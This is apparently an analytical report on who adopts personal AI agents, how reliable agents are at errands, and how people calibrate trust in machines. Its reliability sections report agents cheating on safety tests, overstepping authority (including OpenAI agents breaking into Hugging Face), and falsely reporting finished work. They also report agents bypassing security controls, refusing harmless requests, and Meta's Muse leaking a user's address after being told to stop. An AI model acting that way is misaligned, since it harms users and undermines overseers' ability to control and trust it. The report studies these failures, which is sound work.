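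The evidence is mixed on whether men are more open to agents than women. Among Australians, 28% of men and 24% of women would consider a personal agent, a difference small enough to be chance. In SEON's survey, 56% of American women and 43% of men were uncomfortable with an agent using their card.

The gap between men and women seems to depend mostly on the size of the purchase. In a survey of 1,000 Americans that YouGov ran with Visa, 12% of both men and women were "very likely" to let AI buy things for them. But among those who were at least somewhat likely, 25% of men and 12% of women would let it spend more than $100 without authorisation. Only about 420 people were in this group, so the true gap could be as small as six points or as large as 20. If men and women were equally likely to be in the group, about one in ten of all men and one in twenty of all women would allow this spending.

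Men in the survey also wanted more monitoring. Among likely users, 65% of men and 51% of women would use real-time spending notifications. A man who reads every alert may run less risk with a $150 limit than a woman does with a $50 limit and no monitoring.

The speed at which the gender gap in chatbot use closed is a poor guide to how fast a gap in agents' spending limits would close, because trying a chatbot is free and a bad answer usually does little harm. If women set lower limits because they earn less on average, the difference could last long after both sexes are used to agents.

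### Income, education and occupation

Chatbot use rises with income. Gottfried and colleagues found that 41% of lower-income, 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults used chatbots. That 25-point gap is large, but much smaller than the gap between the youngest and oldest adults. English-speaking Asian Americans were also more likely to use chatbots (70%) than White, Black and Hispanic adults (46% to 49%), and the difference remained after Pew accounted for age, gender, income and education.

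Charging for agents could widen the gap in delegation between richer and poorer people. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is 0.8% of a $30,000 income but 0.16% of a $150,000 one. Muse is free for most people, so researchers could study its users to see how much of the gap remains when people don't have to pay.

Perplexity has published much better data on who uses agents, as distinct from chatbots. In July 2025 it released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) covers hundreds of millions of queries from millions of Comet users, up to 22 October 2025. Five of the six researchers worked at Perplexity and the sixth at Harvard. The paper counts a person as an agent adopter after a single query in which the agent took control of the browser or acted in another app, such as email.

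The researchers compared groups using two ratios. The adoption ratio is a group's share of agent adopters divided by its share of Comet users. The usage ratio is its share of all agent queries divided by its share of users. A ratio above 1 means the group adopts or uses the agent more than its size would suggest.

| Group | Share of Comet users | Adoption ratio | Usage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had access from 9 July | 4.3% | 1.79 | 4.40 |
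| Had access from 2 October | 67.4% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Marketing and sales | 7.2% | 1.24 | 1.46 |
| Digital technology | 26.4% | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Students | 12.4% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Healthcare and human services | 4.9% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Public service and safety | 3.4% | 0.79 | 0.53 |

People who got access in July made, on average, nine times as many agent queries as those who got access in October. This ratio overstates how much keener the early users were, because they had 15 weeks of access and the October group had three. Per week of access, the July group made less than twice as many queries. The July users were also either subscribers to a $200-a-month plan or people from a waiting list, so they were probably richer or keener than most.

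Differences between occupations look modest in the ratios, which compare only people who had already installed Comet. Technology workers made up 26% of users and agricultural workers 0.9%, so much of the difference between occupations had arisen before anyone tried the agent.

Software inferred each user's occupation from a sample of their queries, which could easily misclassify people. Hospitality and tourism had the highest adoption ratio, at 1.36, but 35% of that group's agent queries were about travel, so the software may have counted some people planning a holiday as workers in the industry.

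Yang and colleagues also left out business accounts and anyone who had told Perplexity not to keep their data for training, so their sample probably missed some of the most cautious users. In a separate survey of early users, the typical respondent was a man of 35 or older who worked full-time in technology.

The study is only indirect evidence about consequential tasks. Help with course exercises was the most common task, at 9% of agent queries. Shopping accounted for 10%, much of it searching for and comparing products. A marketing manager who uses an agent all day to sort through LinkedIn profiles may still book her own flights.

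### Experience with AI and knowledge about it

People who already use AI are more willing to let it act for them, as YouGov found when it asked about negotiating a purchase. The same is true of errands. In a survey described in PYMNTS's *Everyday Planning and Shopping Lead Consumer Shift to AI Assistants*, about 44% of people who did not use conversational AI would not let an agent do any of the personal tasks listed, while more than one in five were interested in using one for planning, shopping or similar tasks. *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* (Webster, 2026) also names experience with AI as a predictor of who will be ready first.

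Some people who do not regularly use AI may object to the provider more than to the agent, and might accept the same agent from their bank. PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* reports that only 3% of this group would trust an AI company to provide an agent.

People who know less about AI are more willing to use it for many tasks, according to *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025). In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and rated how far they would use it for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). On average, ten more correct answers went with a rating about half a point lower. In a survey of 401 online workers, those who knew less about AI also reported using it more often.

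Tully and colleagues' explanation is that AI seems magical to people who do not know how it works, particularly when it does something that appears to need human qualities such as humour or emotion. Their last study, which asked 1,006 people whether they would prefer an AI or a human to do various tasks, supports this. People who knew less about AI were more favourable to it than people who knew more when a task seemed to need distinctly human qualities, but less favourable when it needed only abilities like logic or calculation.

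Careless answers could account for some of this. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the test and report using tools they have never opened. Random clicking could also produce the reversal, because it pulls answers towards the middle of the scale, raising them for unpopular uses of AI and lowering them for popular ones. In the undergraduate study, 42% of participants failed an attention check. The result held when the researchers excluded them, so carelessness is a less likely explanation there.

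If the pattern is real, the first people to delegate will differ by task. People who know a lot about AI might be quicker to let an agent compare phone tariffs or pay a bill, and people who know little might be quicker to let it write a condolence letter. The dispute over the $85 internet bill involves both kinds of work because the agent has to calculate the overcharge and then argue with the provider.

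In another of the studies, with 1,000 participants, people who knew less about AI were more interested in AI products but rated AI as less capable and feared it more. They may therefore rely on an agent more while trusting it less. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that advertising AI as magic may lead people to overestimate it. That is plausible, but these studies did not compare anyone's expectations with how well an AI performed, so they do not show that people who know less over-trust AI. The danger of overestimating AI is probably greatest where a task feels human and the result is hard to check, such as negotiation.

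### Country

Americans are somewhat more open to agents than Australians. In Conjointly's surveys, 32% of Americans would consider using one, compared with 26% of Australians, a gap too wide to be sampling error alone. Indians seem much more open than either. ANI's *60% of Indian Consumers Want Personal AI Agents* (2026), an account of an Adobe report, says 60% of Indian consumers were interested in creating a personal agent. That figure isn't directly comparable to the American 32%, because being interested in creating an agent is a weaker commitment than considering using one.

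Adobe's figures allow a fairer comparison. Among Indian consumers, 61% were comfortable with an agent dealing with a company's human staff, compared with 45% of consumers overall. For an agent dealing with a company's AI agent, the figures were 58% and 35%.

A larger but older study had similar results. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 19,504 adults in 28 countries in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Tully and colleagues averaged the answers to four of its questions, such as whether AI products make life easier. Agreement ranged from 37% in the least receptive country to 80% in the most receptive. Countries that scored lower on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy on a scale from 0 to 1, were more receptive, with agreement about eight percentage points higher for each 0.1 difference in score.

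Actual use of agents shows the reverse. Across the 100 countries with the most adopters, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between GDP per person and agent adopters per million people (both on log scales). The correlation with years of schooling was 0.75. Rich countries also have more schooling, so these figures cannot show which of the two matters. They also cannot show whether richer people within each country use agents more.

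People in poorer countries can be more willing to use agents than people in richer ones and still use them less, if they cannot afford or get access to them. For most of the period that Yang and colleagues studied, only subscribers, students and people from the waiting list could use Comet. If companies offer free agents that work well in Hindi and with Indian payment systems, India could quickly overtake richer countries in use. But the survey figures probably overstate India's lead in willingness, because Ipsos polled people online, and in poorer countries people who are online tend to be richer and more urban than the rest of the population.

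### Older and disabled people

An agent could be most useful to people who find ordinary errands hard. A 78-year-old with arthritis and poor eyesight might need a whole morning to change an insurance policy online. They may also struggle to read the agent's approval screen, or to replace any savings the agent loses.

Older people seem well aware of the risk. In SEON's survey, 61% of Boomers had little or no confidence that they could tell whether an agent's request for information or account access was legitimate, compared with 28% of Millennials. Deloitte found that among bank customers, 34% of Boomers and 55% of Millennials trusted recommendations from generative AI.

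Younger people's greater confidence in spotting scams may not reflect greater skill. In a global survey by Mastercard, 43% of Gen Z and 39% of Millennials said they had engaged with a scam attempt, compared with 14% of Boomers. Yet about one in five people in the two younger generations were "very confident" they could identify threats, against fewer than one in ten Boomers. Younger people may simply encounter more scams, and some older victims may not realise they were deceived. But if the pattern carries over to agents, the people who delegate first may also most overrate their ability to notice when something has gone wrong.

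SEON's published results cover generations and gender but not disability, and an average for all adults is a poor guide to disabled people's behavior. A blind man who cannot use a shop's website because its buttons have no text labels gains far more from an agent than a sighted customer does. He also has more trouble checking its work, since the order details may be on the same unusable website. His trust could stay mismatched to the agent's reliability for longer, even after dozens of orders, unless he learns of its errors some other way, such as through a bank alert.

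Help from relatives also makes adoption figures harder to interpret. If a daughter sets up an agent on her father's phone and approves its purchases from her own, a survey might count him as an adopter even though he never decided to trust the agent.

### Will the age gap close?

Three kinds of effect can make a 70-year-old less likely than a 35-year-old to use an agent:

- An age effect comes from the stage of life. People may hand over more errands when they have young children and become more careful with money when they retire.
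- A cohort effect comes from when someone was born. People who grew up with smartphones may stay more comfortable with technology all their lives.
- A period effect changes behaviour at every age at about the same time, as the launch of a free agent might.

A single survey cannot separate age from cohort, because everyone who is 70 in 2026 was born in 1955 or 1956. Repeated surveys do not fully solve the problem. If willingness depends on all three in straight lines, then

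willingness = a × age + p × year + c × birth year

Birth year is the year minus age, so this becomes

willingness = (a − c) × age + (p + c) × year

Surveys can reveal a − c and p + c but not a, p and c separately, because raising a and c by the same amount and lowering p by that amount would leave both a − c and p + c unchanged.

Pew Research Center's *Adults under 50 are most likely to use chatbots* (2026) gives figures from two surveys, but Pew changed the question's wording between them.

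| Age | August 2024 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | +11 |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | +20 |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | +17 |
| 65 or over | 12% | 23% | +11 |

In those 18 months, about a tenth of the people aged 50 to 64 turned 65, and people turning 50 took their place. If nobody had changed their habits, and the newcomers used chatbots as much as other people in their thirties and forties, use in the group would have risen from 25% to about 27%, but it rose to 42%. Growing 18 months older can hardly explain the rest, so nearly all of the increase must be a period effect.

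If the gap between younger and older people is mainly a cohort effect, it will take decades to close, as people who are comfortable with agents grow old. If it is mainly an age effect, it will not close, because today's keen 35-year-olds will become more cautious as they age. A period effect can close it within years, but only if older people change faster than younger ones. In Pew's figures, the youngest and oldest groups both gained 11 points, so the gap did not change. It will probably start to shrink when use among young adults approaches its ceiling.

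About seven in ten non-users told Pew that they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using one. Only 21% thought it at least somewhat likely that they would start. If all of them did, total use would rise from 49% to about 60%, which is roughly the pace of growth over the previous 18 months.

If the difference between Gen Z and Millennials over card payments comes from income and family workload, it is an age effect, and Gen Z will become more willing as they earn more and have children. If it comes from a lasting suspicion of AI, it is a cohort effect, and they will still be warier at 40. Researchers could test this by following a few thousand people in their twenties for two or three years to see whether those who get a pay rise or have a baby become more willing than those who do not.

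Chatbot use gives some reason to expect that the oldest adults will lag the youngest by less with agents than the ten years seen with smartphones and online banking. Few people used chatbots before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so people aged 65 or over, whose usage was 23% in February 2026, reached that level at most about three years after the youngest adults. But trying a free chatbot is much easier than trusting an agent with a bank card. A lag of three to ten years seems reasonable for setting up an agent, and the upper half of that range is more likely for letting one spend money.

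## How reliable are agents at the tasks people would give them?

In November 2026, the leading AI models completed roughly 80% to 90% of the tasks in one test of computer use, and the best of them matched a professional's work on about 40% of freelance projects. Such scores are a good guide to what agents can do. But they are averages over many tasks, often with only one attempt at each, so they don't reliably predict whether an agent will pay the right bill every month or how much damage it will do when it fails.

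### Why average success is not enough

Suppose agents A and B both succeed at 80% of errands. Agent A always succeeds at eight out of ten kinds of errand and always fails at the other two, while agent B has an 80% chance of success at any errand. A shopper who gives agent A her weekly grocery order soon finds out whether it can do the job. Agent B has only a 41% chance of getting four weekly orders right in a row, and even after three correct orders, it still has a 20% chance of getting the fourth wrong.

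Small error rates also compound. If each step succeeds with probability r, and all n steps have to go right, the task succeeds with probability rⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete a 20-step task about 82% of the time. The same formula gives the chance that an agent completes n separate tasks without failing any, where r is its success rate per task.

| Success rate per step or task | All 20 go right | All 52 go right |
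|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 7% |
| 99% | 82% | 59% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 77% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% |

Someone who delegates one task a week to an agent with a 99% success rate has a 41% chance of at least one failure within a year.

The formula assumes that failures are independent and that the agent never repairs them. A 99% reliable agent that catches and fixes half its mistakes moves to the 99.5% row. Failures can also cluster, as agent A's do, and a user who learns to avoid the two kinds of errand where they cluster will get much better results than those in the table.

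A failure rate also doesn't show how much each failure costs. Over 100 tasks, an agent that fails five times and wastes $5 each time costs its user $25, while an agent that fails once, by accepting an internet contract that costs $200 to leave, costs its user $200 despite its higher success rate.

### Four parts of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, an approach taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

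Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. One way to score the consistency of outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because its user knows what to expect. Consistency can also be measured by how similar the agent's actions and use of computing are from run to run.

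Robustness is how well an agent keeps performing when conditions change. The score is the agent's success rate under the new conditions divided by its success rate under normal conditions, capped at 1. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time when a user writes "cancel my subscription" but 60% when the user writes "end my plan", its robustness to wording is 0.75. Other tests make the agent's tools fail or change the format of dates.

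Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to have failed. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. The combined score for predictability is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that always answers 80 and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated and gets a respectable 0.84, even though its ratings can't help a user decide which errands to check.

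Safety is the severity of failure as well as its frequency:

safety = 1 − (chance of breaking a rule × average severity when it does)

Rabanser and colleagues rate a violation's severity as 0.25 if it is minor, 0.5 if medium and 1 if serious. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.98 for safety. They leave safety out of their overall score because 0.98 looks excellent even if some of the violations are large wrong charges. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise warns that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic.

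### Whether reliability has kept up with capability

Rabanser and colleagues published their study in February 2026 and later updated it to cover 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer service requests from another test, τ-bench. They tried each task five times and also tried five rewordings of each.

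Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model. Most models handled broken tools well, but some still had trouble when a request was reworded. Consistency stayed low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

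The way consistency is scored may explain some of its stagnation. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now succeeds in three runs out of five, its consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0.04, although most users would prefer the newer agent. The share of tasks that an agent gets right in every run is a more useful figure for someone delegating a payment.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails must be reliable, so its reliability needs no separate measure, but they note that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Capability does guarantee more consistency as average success rises. With average success of 60%, the consistency score can be as low as 0.04, but with 95% it cannot fall below 0.81. Even then, the failures in the remaining 5% of attempts could be trivial or disastrous.

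Later measurements are mixed. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested five OpenAI agents, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on reproducing the results of scientific papers. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran 50 tasks repeatedly and found that results varied on 18% of them for the steadiest model, GPT-Sol, and on 46% for Anthropic's Sonnet. These changes almost cancelled out in each model's average score, so the average alone would have hidden them. The 46% figure is uncertain, because an earlier round with Sonnet, on 87 tasks that included these 50, found variation on only 25%.

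Safety can improve faster. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model oversteps its authority when a task is hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, overstepped in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is encouraging for anyone delegating a difficult bill dispute, but scoring zero on one company's own test does not mean the behaviour has disappeared.

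On balance, reliability rose more slowly than capability up to mid-2026. The study by Rabanser and colleagues does not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so this may no longer be true.

### Shopping, booking and filling in forms

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing everyday errands. It tested agents on 153 tasks on 144 live websites, including purchases, appointments and job applications. Software blocked the final request before an order or booking went through, and an AI judge compared the agent's work with a person's. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks. It completed three of the six finance tasks and three of the 13 travel tasks, too few tasks to draw firm conclusions about either area.

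In many of these failures, a user would have lost only time and the money spent on the attempt. Websites blocked agents as bots, and some agents refused harmless requests or stopped before the last step. An average attempt by Sonnet 4.6 cost $7.51, about half of what avoiding a 45-minute phone call was worth to the household in the internet dispute.

The models tested on ClawBench are also out of date. By August, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 67.2% on WildClawBench, a different set of 60 tasks that uses the same agent software, OpenClaw. Current models would probably do much better on ClawBench too. But ClawBench leaves out tasks that need a code sent to a phone, a government ID check or several irreversible actions in a row, all of which people encounter with banks and public services.

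Choosing what to buy is easier to test. In *RealWorldShop* (2026), the highest success rates were 91% for requests that clearly named a single item, 76% for requests with several aims and 74% for vague requests for a set of items. An agent may therefore be good at buying a particular kettle but noticeably worse at buying "everything we need for a camping trip". The scores cover only product choice, not late deliveries or returns.

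Agents sometimes fail because of the shop's website. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested 555 merchants' websites with two programs that openly identified themselves as automated. Neither program could read the home page at 18.9% of the sites, or at 43% of the 35 travel sites. The programs could work out the full price, including taxes and fees, at only 18 of 330 online stores, partly because many stores let them read very little. An agent with a strict hotel budget might have to guess the tax or give up, however good its model is. Agents that run in a person's own browser may get into more sites, but they still can't read a fee that the site doesn't show.

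### Computer use and paid work

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model, released in November, with several rivals.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use (OSWorld 2.1, partial) | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% | 81.5% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% | Not given |

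The OSWorld figures come from an offline set of tasks, so the agents did not face websites that block bots or change their layout. Agents can also be slow. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the earlier OSWorld 2.0 and took roughly 40 minutes per task, which is fine for filling in a tax form but too slow for buying concert tickets. AutomationBench covers business processes, which tend to follow clearer rules than a family's plans do.

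The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Scores have risen quickly, from 2.5% for the best agent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) to 17.9% for Fable 5.2's immediate predecessor. The index probably understates how well agents handle errands, since ordering groceries is much easier than most freelance projects. It also leaves out the main danger of errands, which is that a mistake such as paying the wrong person takes effect at once, whereas a client can reject a bad design before using it.

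### Cheating

An agent can also appear to succeed by breaking the rules. The security company Gray Swan reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) that, across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

The two Gemini models differ even though the same company makes them, so a brand is a poor guide to this kind of reliability. This matters for personal agents because companies can change the model behind them, as OpenAI did when it moved some of Dots' work to a cheaper model.

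Gray Swan's scenarios test safety and are not a sample of household errands, so their 4.1% cheating rate can't be applied to tasks like ordering groceries. Cheating is also hard to count. In its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute defines it as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules prohibit. The Institute finds cases with an AI monitor, which can miss some, so it treats the totals as lower bounds.

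### Failures that users may not see

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, catalogued agent failures that users described on Reddit. They collected 163,487 posts from eight communities, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. They sorted 120 posts about failures by hand, then used an AI model to look for types they had missed, which added six and brought the total to 23 types in seven groups. A classifier then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. The examples in the table are invented.

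| Group | Share of reported failures | What it could look like in an errand |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting time or money, or stopping early | 29.0% | Reloads a sold-out ticket page for an hour |
| Ignoring instructions or the agreed plan | 26.8% | Books a flight with a stop after the user asked for a direct one |
| Misreporting its work, tools or sources | 17.3% | Reports that it sent a complaint that is still a draft |
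| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Accepts a 24-month contract without asking |
| Flattery or false confidence | 6.8% | Insists that a deposit is refundable without checking |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Gives a stranger the user's address |
| Meeting the goal in name only | 1.9% | Lowers the internet bill by cancelling the service |

The shares do not show how often agents fail, because people are more likely to post about dramatic or annoying experiences. Most of the posts came from communities about coding or running AI models. The researchers also left out cases where the agent couldn't do the task, which may be the most common failure.

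They therefore surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August, each of whom judged five types of failure. How often a type appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many of these users had experienced it. The types they rated most serious tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice. These included bypassing security controls, taking a consequential action without asking, passing work to other agents without permission, and falsely reporting that a job was done.

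These ratings are opinions about what people would notice, not tests of whether they do. But they make sense, because all four failures can leave a result that looks normal. If an agent wrongly reports that it cancelled a subscription, the user may find out only from the next card statement. An approval step helps only when the agent asks before acting.

### When agents negotiate with each other

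An agent's results in a negotiation depend partly on the agent it faces. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had Claude interview 69 of its employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy or sell. Their agents then haggled with one another without asking for approval. In the version of the market where employees actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

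Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was selling it and $2.45 less when Opus was buying it, or 13% and 12% of the average price of about $20. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Employees rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, so a bad price can be another failure that users don't notice.

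Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by sellers who gave that instruction. Better instructions may therefore not make up for a weaker agent.

The experiment was small, and colleagues trading ping-pong balls have little reason to exploit one another, so an internet provider would be a tougher opponent. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the stronger model at a higher price. If using a weaker agent cost the household 12% of its $85 monthly bill, the household would overpay by about $10 a month, or roughly $245 over a two-year contract. It is unknown whether the gap would be that large in a real dispute.

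Sellers can also influence agents without negotiating. Consumer Reports' *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit* describes studies from Columbia Business School and Microsoft Research in which page layout and product badges affected what shopping agents chose. Low-quality sellers could get some agents to choose them by responding quickly with misleading claims.

### Documented losses

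Public evidence of harm to consumers consists mostly of individual stories. The $31 eggs were a small loss, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that Operator bought them without getting confirmation, as it should have. The emails that OpenClaw deleted from Summer Yue's inbox may have mattered much more.

A case from September involved little money but a serious loss of privacy. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle messages about a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* recounts that Muse accepted a lower price, gave the buyer Robb's address and wrote that he was at home when he wasn't. The buyer had driven there with his wife and daughter. Robb then told Muse to stop sharing the address, but Muse gave it out again when he tested it with friends.

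This account rests largely on Robb's own posts. Sood (2026) notes in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was investigating and that Muse may have acted within permissions Robb had already given. Even so, the case combines three of the failures in the taxonomy: exceeding authority, misreporting the facts and exposing private information. The exposure cannot be undone, because a stranger now knows where Robb lives.

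Stories like this cannot show how common losses are. If one in 10,000 of the people who had set up Muse by late October had lost money through it, there would be about 1,000 victims, and journalists might have written about only a few. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that some of the world's biggest banks are warning customers to be careful with shopping agents, but these warnings don't measure how often customers lose money. Banks' records of disputed payments would be better evidence, although some people may not bother to complain while legal protection remains "murky", as *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes it.

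### Tasks with and without measurements

Of these studies, only Rabanser and colleagues' measures all four parts of reliability, and it tests agents only on finding information and on handling airline bookings and refunds. The airline test is only indirectly relevant to personal agents because the agent in it works for the airline. A passenger's agent would have to gather the evidence, make the passenger's case and decide whether to accept a voucher.

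Tests of shopping, booking and form-filling measure how often agents succeed, but there is little evidence on how consistent they are or how severe their failures are. The evidence on haggling is limited to price differences from a single office. None of these tests measures how reliably an agent disputes a household bill, moves money between a person's accounts, changes the timing of a medicine or sends sensitive messages in someone's name. There is some evidence about car-buying advice, but none about purchases. When Consumer Reports tried three chatbots as advisers on buying a car, ChatGPT recommended models that don't exist.

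*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes testing financial agents with repeated runs, separate scores for each part of reliability, and minimum results that testers set in advance. To be 95% confident that an agent fails at fewer than 1% of tasks of a given kind, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would still pass 300 in a row about 5% of the time. A household that disputes one bill a year could never collect that many results, though a company with millions of users could do so in a day.

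## How do people learn how far to trust a machine?

People learn how far to trust a machine mostly from the failures they notice. This works fairly well when a failure is obvious, as when a car won't start, but badly when it is hidden, as when an agent wrongly reports that it has cancelled a subscription. People also revise their beliefs slowly, carry them over from one task to another, and watch a machine less once they trust it. Even after months of use, their trust can be well above or below the machine's reliability.

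### What trust rests on

Lee and See reviewed research on autopilots, factory controllers and other automatic systems in *Trust in automation* (2004). They found that trust rests on three kinds of information: what the machine has done so far (performance), how it works (process), and why someone built it (purpose). A person might trust Muse to book a flight because it booked the last three correctly, because it lists the airlines it compared, or because she believes Meta built it to save her time. Meta's plan to take a cut of transactions weakens the last reason without making Muse worse at booking flights.

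New users haven't yet seen how a machine performs, so they often base their trust on what it is meant to do. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who read a description of a machine's purpose began with a lot of faith in it. Trust that has only one basis tends to be fragile, so a user who knows Muse only from advertisements may quickly give up on it after a mistake.

What people hear from others also affects how far they trust a machine. False alarms usually make people slower to respond to warnings, but in one study a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted this effect.

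### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Besides calibration, Lee and See consider how much people's trust changes with a machine's reliability (resolution) and how much it differs by task or over time (specificity). These distinctions would matter if, for example, an agent succeeded in 95% of grocery orders but only 60% of bill disputes.

If a user expects a 78% success rate for both groceries and disputes, her trust lacks functional specificity because she doesn't distinguish between the tasks. Another user expects 80% for groceries and 75% for disputes. He ranks them correctly, but his trust has poor resolution because his expectations differ by only five points when the actual success rates differ by 35. If an update then raises the success rate for disputes to 80% and a third user still expects 60%, her trust lacks temporal specificity.

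### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation and "disuse" to mean the neglect of useful automation. Lee and See give the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of misuse. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their examples of disuse include paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

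According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers overlook how rare the real problem is. Suppose an agent warns its user about 99% of fraudulent payment requests and 1% of honest ones. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, only about one warning in 11 is correct. Users would soon learn to ignore the warnings, even though the detector is very accurate.

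People are more likely to rely too much on a machine when they are busy. In experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only job was to watch a machine caught almost all its failures, while people with other tasks missed many. Experienced pilots had the same problem. This is discouraging for personal agents, because people delegate errands so that they can do something else. In one flight simulation, people who took over a monitoring task for ten minutes became much better at noticing later failures, so users may benefit from handling an occasional bill dispute themselves.

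### Measuring calibration

The simplest measure is B − R, the success rate a person expects minus the actual rate. Researchers can also count how often people rely on a machine when it is wrong and how often they refuse its help when it is right. The table shows two invented users of an agent that gets 80 of 100 tasks right. Both expect it to succeed 80% of the time, so B − R is zero for each.

| | Accepts results at random | Spots most errors |
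|---|---|---|
| Correct results accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong results accepted | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Relies when the agent is wrong | 80% | 20% |
| Refuses when the agent is right | 20% | 5% |

If each wrong result costs $50, the first user loses $800 and the second $200, even though they hold the same beliefs and accept the same number of results.

The two rates can also mislead. If the effort of checking outweighs the average loss it prevents, a sensible user will accept everything. She then relies on the agent in 100% of its failures, which looks like extreme over-trust even if she knows the failure rate exactly. Researchers therefore need to know how much harm errors do and how much effort checks take before they call someone's reliance a mistake.

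### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known sets of experiments seem to conflict on whether people trust machines too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. In the first, 361 people used data from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts for ten more students or on their own.

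In all four studies that varied what people saw, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the human. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts across the five studies, 83% saw the model do better. Seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in it every time, while seeing a human's larger errors clearly reduced confidence in the human in only one study.

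These errors were hard to miss. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so fewer than a fifth were close enough to win the bonus. People would see far fewer errors to react to from an agent that gets nine in ten grocery orders right.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports almost the opposite result from six experiments, in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating a quantity from an image and predicting the popularity of songs. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than other people did, and were less accurate as a result.

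Whether people have seen the machine fail explains much of the disagreement. In the 2015 studies, participants who had not seen the model's forecasts were more confident in the model than in the human, which is consistent with *Algorithm appreciation*. Participants who watched the model fail lost confidence in it.

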